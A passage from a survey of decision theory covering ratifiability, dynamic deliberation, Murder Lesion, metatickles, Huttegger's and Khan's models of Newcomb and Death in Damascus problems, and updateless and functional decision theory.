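If Player 1 starts with equal probabilities, Player 2 has no reason to prefer either reply, so L and R are each worth 0.5 to Player 1, less than A. The Darwin rule moves her towards A while keeping L and R equally likely, and she ends up with 0.6. Harper argues that she should choose L. R makes no sense for her, because Player 2's best reply would leave her with 0.2, so a Player 2 who gets to move should infer L and answer l, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 1.

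The outcome with A is still a Nash equilibrium, so the example is consistent with Skyrms's theorem. But it shows that much depends on the starting probabilities, which the theory leaves largely open. The same difficulty arises without a second player. In the Nice Demon problem, an agent who starts 90 per cent confident of Act 1 ends up with a reward of 1 when she could have had 2. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, holds that the act with the larger reward is the rational choice there, although both acts are ratifiable.

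### When the only ratifiable act is a bad one

Skyrms had argued in 1984, with an example he called the shell game, that an agent should sometimes reject the only ratifiable act. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives a simpler case. The agent may open a black box, a white box or neither. A predictor has filled the boxes according to what it expected her to do:

| Prediction | In the black box | In the white box |
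|---|---|---|
| She opens black | $2 | $1,000,000 |
| She opens white | $1,000 | $1 |
| She opens neither | nothing | nothing |

If she opens neither, she gets one cent. Opening either box is unratifiable, because if she supposes that she opens one, the other looks better. Opening neither is ratifiable, because she would then expect both boxes to be empty. Yet with an accurate predictor, opening either box pays at least a dollar.

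An agent who follows Skyrms's theory usually avoids the bad act. From almost any starting point, deliberation leads her to indecision between the boxes. If the predictor is perfect, she reaches equilibrium when her probability of opening the black box is about one in a thousand, and U is then about $999 for opening either box. But opening neither is also an equilibrium, and an agent who starts out very confident that she will open neither will stay there. Schwarz notes that an agent who could jump directly to the best equilibrium would do better, although such a jump would not be a response to evidence.

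### A predictor who foresees how indecision ends

In the existence result, a state of indecision is valued at the average U of the acts involved. Schwarz argued in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) that this can be the wrong value. His example is a man choosing between two cities who knows that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting there. Suppose dying is worth −10 and surviving 0. If the man is evenly undecided, each city has a U of −5, and so does his indecision on the averaging rule. But if Death can also foresee how the indecision will end, the man is certain to die, and being undecided is worth −10. Both cities then look better than remaining undecided, so indecision is not stable, and neither city is ratifiable.

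The objection also applies to the Mean Demon. At the balance point, the status quo is −33⅓ on the original payoffs. But the agent is certain that the demon has foreseen her act, so she expects to lose 50 with probability 2/3 and 100 with probability 1/3, an average loss of 66⅔. The balance at $999 in the two-box case disappears for the same reason, since she knows she will find only a dollar or two.

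In the comments, a reader whom Schwarz calls Dmitri replied that Brouwer's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. If indecision is added to the list of acts, with a payoff of −10 whichever city Death is waiting in, the equilibrium gives indecision probability 0 and each city probability 1/2. But this amounts to telling the man to be undecided while forbidding him to choose indecision. Dmitri concluded that Skyrms's followers should not treat indecision as an option at all. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but said that a theory which recommends it must take account of its disadvantages. The 50–50 state is an equilibrium only if one ignores them.

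Schwarz seems right that the mathematics, which is not in dispute, cannot settle how much indecision is worth. One could instead treat a state of indecision as a set of beliefs about what one will do, with no process that turns it into an act. Schwarz objects that decision theory should connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, not just with more beliefs. He also imagines a case in which Death predicts firm decisions correctly only 60 per cent of the time but always foresees how indecision ends. A firm choice of either city then gives the man a 40 per cent chance of survival, so perhaps he should make one even though it is unratifiable.

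### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan (2007) used decisions of this kind to argue that causal decision theory is false. In his Murder Lesion case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a rival. She would benefit from killing him and suffer if she missed. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss.

In Joyce's figures, shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, and refraining is worth 0. The agent gives probability 0.3 to having the lesion. People with the lesion shoot with probability 0.7 and others with probability 0.1, so her probability of having the lesion is 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she refrains. At the start, the U of shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But neither act is ratifiable, because shooting is worth −5 on the supposition that she shoots and would have been worth 7.5 on the supposition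 that she refrains. Tossing a coin to decide doesn't help at this stage if the toss gives no evidence about the lesion, because shooting outright is still worth 4, which is more than any mixture of the two acts.

Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting, which he and many of the people he asked found irrational. An agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way does not stop there. As she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she also becomes more confident that she has the lesion. The acts balance when the probability of the lesion reaches 0.5. If she holds the values 0.75 and 0.125 fixed, this happens when her probability of shooting is 0.6:

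0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5

Joyce also considers an agent who holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot. This agent reaches equilibrium when her probability of shooting is 0.4, since 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The first agent treats her choice as unconstrained by the lesion, while the second treats hers as partly an effect of it. Joyce leans towards the second view but has no decisive argument for it. On either view, the agent ends up indifferent between shooting and refraining.

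### Whether the agent must reach equilibrium before acting

Joyce (2011) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that the theory already requires the agent to deliberate this far. She should act on her utilities only when they take account of all the free evidence about what her acts would cause. A blackjack player who could look at her face-down card for free would be foolish to ask for another card without looking. Discovering that shooting currently looks better is similar evidence, because it bears on whether the agent has the lesion. The agent must therefore keep deliberating until no such evidence remains, and she may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin.

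Joyce accepts that the agent will regret either act. At the balance point in the example above, she thinks she is as likely as not to have the lesion, so she sees an even chance that the facts will warrant her regret. Her current U already reflects this, and a separate ban on unratifiable acts would count it twice. Joyce holds this view even when nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, which is where Egan's intuition is hardest to resist. He suspects that the intuition comes partly from a bias towards leaving things as they are.

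Frank Arntzenius (2008) also requires equilibrium, but for a different reason. Joyce reports that Arntzenius saw unstable decisions as a real defect in causal decision theory and wanted to add a requirement that a rational person not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Armendt (2019) reports in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Arntzenius held that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and that the step-by-step process is only a way of seeing that an equilibrium exists. On his view, a mixed act is just the agent's final probabilities for her acts.

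Armendt thinks that causal decision theory needs neither addition. At every stage of deliberation, it endorses the act with the highest U by the agent's current beliefs. If she must act at the start of Murder Lesion, she should shoot, and if she has just become confident that she has the lesion, she should refrain. He argues that Egan's mistake was to use the beliefs she would have later to judge a recommendation based on her initial beliefs. This is close to Skyrms's advice about the Mean Demon. Armendt also quotes a passage from Skyrms's book in which an agent who runs out of time treats her present utilities as her best estimates.

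The disagreement matters less than it first appears to. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that an agent may stop early if deliberation has a downside, and all three allow her to break a tie at equilibrium. Armendt even suggests that people who recognise the structure of such a problem can "just pick" an act without calculating the equilibrium. When further thought has no downside, Joyce has the better case, since an agent who shoots immediately ignores evidence she could have had without any loss. But his argument gives her no reason to prefer one act over the other once she has that evidence. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls dynamic deliberation promising but still considers it an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond to unstable decisions.

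## Evidential deliberation after 1990, and functional and updateless decision theory

Skyrms, Joyce and Armendt describe deliberators who compare acts by U. An evidentialist, who compares acts by V, can also revise her beliefs as she comes to see what she is likely to do. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about whether revising her beliefs in this way would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey at first thought it would, but later denied that the problem involved a decision at all.

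### Jeffrey's later view

By the time he wrote *Decision*, Jeffrey had given up on ratifiability. He now thought that Newcomb's problem was badly posed, because the usual description specifies too many of the agent's conditional probabilities. It makes her act a good sign of the prediction and the prediction a good sign of her act. If M is the proposition that the million is in the box, these probabilities together fix the odds on her act:

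pr(one box) / pr(both boxes) = [pr(one box | M) × pr(M | both boxes)] / [pr(both boxes | M) × pr(M | one box)]

Suppose the million has probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and one-boxing has probability 0.9 given the million. The right-hand side is then (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so the agent must give each act probability 1/2. If she holds all three conditional probabilities fixed, she can never become confident of either act, but a decision should end with one act close to certain.

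She can escape by holding fixed only the probabilities of M given each act. Jeffrey agrees that only these stay fixed in ordinary decisions. As the student from his 1965 theory becomes more confident that she will study, her probability of passing given that she studies stays at 0.9, while her probability of having studied given that she passes goes up. Jeffrey takes this constancy to show that she treats studying as a cause of passing. He sees no reason to expect it in Newcomb's problem, where some hidden state of the agent is responsible for both the act and the prediction. There, the probabilities that stay constant are those given the hidden state, and the agent does not know which state she is in. Jeffrey compares such problems to Escher's endless staircase, where every step looks sound but the whole is impossible.

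If Jeffrey is right, V needs no revision, since it stays constant throughout any genuine decision. The argument works best for Fisher's smoker, whose gene fixes his odds of continuing at 9 to 1 or 1 to 1. It is less convincing for Newcomb's problem because, as he admits, the agent surely can take either one box or both. She still has to act, even if she doesn't know what kind of person she is.

### The metatickle defence

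Ellery Eells had defended evidential decision theory without rejecting Newcomb's problem. Huttegger introduces Eells's defence with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels the tickle, her act gives her no further evidence about the million, and taking both boxes has the higher V.

Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. The common cause of her act and the prediction can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows these, she learns nothing more from her act about the common cause or the prediction, so V equals U. Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Eells also had to assume that the common cause does not work by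 changing the agent's decision rule. Jeffrey's 1981 version of the defence did not require a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, when she already knows nearly everything her act could reveal.

David Lewis objected that this shows only that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem. He argued that someone who cannot quite tell how strong her desires are may well face one, and that a decision theory should be able to guide her too. Huttegger replies that when we compare two theories, we should consider agents who can follow them.

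Skyrms raised a different objection in 1982. He granted that the correlation between act and state disappears as the agent becomes certain of what she will do, but showed that she may never become certain. His model assumes that the agent's probability for an act rises while its V is higher than the alternative's. It also assumes that the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks continuously to zero as her probability for either act approaches 1.

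In an urn model from Jeffrey's *Decision*, the agent's act and the prediction are independent draws from the same urn, which holds tickets for one box and for both boxes in an unknown proportion. If she initially considers every proportion equally likely, the probability of the million is 2/3 given one-boxing and 1/3 given two-boxing. The gap between these probabilities narrows as she becomes more confident about the urn. In the family of beliefs Jeffrey uses, the gap equals p / (1 + p), where p is her probability for the act she is less likely to do. V is higher for two-boxing only when the gap is below 0.001, that is, when p is below 1/999.

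In the model, an agent who starts evenly undecided and follows V moves towards one-boxing, although Jeffrey took the model to show that an agent who thinks long enough will prefer both boxes. When her probability of taking both boxes has fallen to 1/999, the two acts have the same V. If it fell further, V would be higher for taking both boxes and the probability would rise again, so she stays there, almost certain to take one box. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if her probability for it was already above 998/999. Skyrms had described this outcome, in which the deliberator leans heavily towards one box but is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Either act is permissible for her at that point, so she disagrees with the causal theorist, who holds that one-boxing is never permissible.

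Eells answered in 1984 that an agent under pressure to act will avoid such states of indecision. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory does not include a feeling of urgency, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency should push an agent towards taking both boxes when she is nearly certain that she will take only one.

### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's assumption about V but replaces his assumption about the correlation. Skyrms tied the correlation to the agent's confidence in her act, so it stopped shrinking when her confidence stopped changing. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities are separate variables. They move towards each other for as long as she deliberates, whatever she currently expects to do, and once they are equal they stay equal.

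Suppose the probability of the million starts at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and the two values approach each other at the same rate. V favours one-boxing at first, and the agent becomes more confident that she will take one box. When the probabilities reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, the acts have the same V. Skyrms's deliberator would stop there, but Huttegger's continues to examine her own attitudes. The gap between the probabilities then closes further, V begins to favour two-boxing, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger argues that a rational agent has no reason to stop at the point of equality, since the remaining correlation shows that she may still have something to learn. Even if she did pause there, any slight further weakening of the correlation would move her towards two-boxing.

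In this simple version, she ends up assigning probability 1/2 to the million being there, which is odd for someone who trusts the predictor and knows she will take both boxes. Huttegger traces this to the requirement that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Without that requirement, and with some further assumptions, she can end up certain that the box is empty.

Huttegger allows that deliberation may not remove the correlation. It may repeat itself without producing information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by thinking. Huttegger says that an agent acts "with integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts, and restricts the reconciliation to agents who expect to act this way.

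This restriction is significant because, with the standard payoffs, the agent has to reduce the gap from 0.8 to less than 0.001. If she even slightly suspects that the predictor knows something about her that she doesn't, V will still favour one box. Huttegger's model shows that an evidentialist can reach two-boxing by gradual deliberation, which Skyrms's model had put in doubt. But it gives her no reason to believe that her own deliberation will remove so much of the correlation.

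Huttegger's model does not contradict Skyrms's second theorem of 1990, whose proof uses an agent who is certain that the Nice Demon has predicted correctly. In the model, agents with that certainty lie on the boundary, where V leads them to one-boxing. Huttegger notes that under many rules of deliberation an agent who starts on the boundary never leaves it, so the result covers almost all starting points but not all. Similarly, in Jeffrey's urn example, V favours one box up to the moment of decision if the agent is sure that all the tickets are alike. Jeffrey found such certainty very hard to accept as a real possibility. An evidentialist who agrees can dismiss Skyrms's example, but only by restricting the beliefs a rational agent may start with.

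Skyrms's requirement of coherence also limits what Huttegger's agent may know about herself. Away from the boundary, she always ends her deliberation certain that she will two-box. If she could foresee this, she would have to be certain already, since otherwise a bettor could profit from the change she expects. So her deliberation is coherent only if she doesn't know where it will lead.

### Death in Damascus

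Taking both boxes pays more whether or not the million is there, so the choice is easy for a deliberator who has removed the correlation. Khan asked what happens when neither act is better in every state. The example is the story of *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Schwarz's case of a man choosing between two cities is a variant of it. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions of where people will be.

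In Khan's version the traveller is called Tereza. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, then

V(stay) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

V(flee) = 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9

Under evidential decision theory Tereza should stay, since she will almost certainly die in either city and may as well spare herself the journey. Neither act is ratifiable. If she supposes that she stays, U is 0.1 for staying and 8.9 for fleeing. If she supposes that she flees, U is 9.9 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing.

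A causal theorist who deliberates as Joyce recommends looks for the equilibrium. U is 10x for staying and 9 − 10x for fleeing, where x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo. The two are equal when x is 0.45. Since x is 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f), where f is Tereza's probability of fleeing, f at equilibrium is 0.44 / 0.98, or about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474, which does not follow from these payoffs, but the main argument does not depend on the figure.

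Khan then applies Huttegger's method. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and b the probability that he is there given that she flees. V is 10a for staying and 9 − 10b for fleeing, so staying is better if a + b is greater than 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is less. Khan thinks it most plausible that a and b move towards each other at equal speed during deliberation, because Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then stays constant. If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so she ends up certain that she will stay. If Death were right 99 per cent of the time about people who stay but only 85 per cent about people who flee, the sum would be 0.86 and she would end up certain that she will flee.

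In Newcomb's problem, V depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and deliberation that removes the correlation must reduce this difference to zero. In Damascus, V depends on their sum, which the same process may not change. Tereza can reach the causal equilibrium only if she starts at exactly the right balance point, or if her conditional probabilities change unevenly and at just the right speed. Khan concludes that a reconciliation by this method would be contrived.

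V and U agree at the end of Tereza's deliberation, when the correlation has gone and both are 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing. But Huttegger's method does not reproduce the causal theorist's equilibrium, which depends on the correlation. Tereza's final beliefs are also strange. She is certain that she will stay, and although she began by trusting Death's predictions almost completely, she now thinks he is as likely to be in one city as in the other. If certainty of staying made her nearly certain that Death was in Damascus, as certainty of two-boxing can convince Huttegger's agent that the box is empty, fleeing would look better again.

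### Choosing an output or a policy

Metatickles and ratifiability both concern what an agent should believe about the state when she compares her acts, while a separate line of work concerns what she is choosing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagined an AI that has access to its own program and must choose what the program returns for a given input. If a predictor runs the same program, or an equivalent one, the choice also determines the predictor's result. The AI should choose the output with the best overall consequences, counting everywhere the program runs.

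Dai applied this to a problem that Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who starts with $100 and is sure to be predicted correctly ends up with $5,050 on average if she is disposed to pay, and with $100 if she is not. Dai's AI therefore pays, even after seeing the coin land heads. As LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an agent who maximises V or U refuses at that point, although before the toss she would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. People came to call the theory updateless because Dai's AI does not revise its probabilities based on what it observes.

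Dai later revised the theory so that the AI chooses a whole policy, meaning an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For each policy f, the algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the weight given to E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It makes this calculation before it receives any input, and afterwards follows the policy with the highest value.

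Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 and the functional decision theory that he and Nate Soares proposed in 2017 are closely related. In both, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that an accurate prediction depends on the same procedure. This conflicts with the ratifiability test. In that test, an agent who supposes that she takes one box keeps the probability of the million at 0.9 while she considers taking both. A functional decision theorist lets that probability change, because a different output would have led to a different prediction. She compares an expected $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for both, and takes one.

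| Way of choosing | Newcomb's problem | Khan's Damascus problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise V | One box | Stay |
| Maximise V with Huttegger's deliberation | Both boxes | Stay, if the correlation shrinks evenly |
| Maximise U at equilibrium | Both boxes | Undecided, with probability 0.449 of fleeing |
| Functional decision theory | One box | Stay |

Functional decision theory agrees with V in these two problems but differs for Fisher's smoker, who should continue because whether he has the gene doesn't depend on what his decision procedure returns. It also removes the instability from the Mean Demon problem by letting the prediction vary with the choice, so that Act 1 leads to a loss of 50 and Act 2 to a loss of 100. It seems to help less in Murder Lesion. A brain lesion is not a prediction of the agent's output, so there isn't the same reason to let the state vary with her choice.

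The updateless verdict on Damascus is less settled. LessWrong's page on *Death in Damascus* points out that the verdict depends on the rule Death follows, because a policy of fleeing when warned may affect whether Death has an appointment to warn about. Staying is clearly the best policy under one of the two rules the page considers.

Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a process very close to the one Skyrms modelled. A causal agent observes her first impulse, revises her beliefs and reconsiders until she finds a "self-ratifying" decision. The article notes that no definite choice of a city passes this test, and that the standard reply is to allow mixed strategies. The resemblance does not show that Skyrms influenced the article. Dai's post mentions neither Skyrms nor ratifiability.

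Randomising helps only if Death cannot foresee the result. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, the agent chooses a probability x of fleeing, and Death has access to the random number that will determine where she goes. She expects Death to find her whatever x is, so fleeing only adds to her costs and the best choice is x = 0. This is a large change to a causal theory that looks for equilibria, although the post presents it as a small one. The agent now revises her beliefs about where Death is for each x she considers, whereas a causal theorist keeps those beliefs fixed while comparing her options.

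The causal equilibrium does look poor by its results. Tereza's U there is 4.5 for each act, but if Death is right 99 per cent of the time, people who flee with probability 0.449 average about −0.35, while people who stay average 0.1. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such results should decide which pattern of behaviour is rational.

Schwarz rejects that standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. Taking both boxes is then guaranteed to give her $1,000 more than taking one. Even V is higher for taking both, since she already knows the contents, yet functional decision theory still recommends taking one. Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000, but he still considers the one-boxers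 irrational.

He seems right about the act by itself, since an agent who can see the million gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it is better to be someone who would leave it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests a way to accept both claims. It keeps the recommendations of these theories but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory. A causal theorist could then agree that people have reason to become one-boxers, and even to keep to that policy when they see the money, without giving up U as the measure of what an act achieves.
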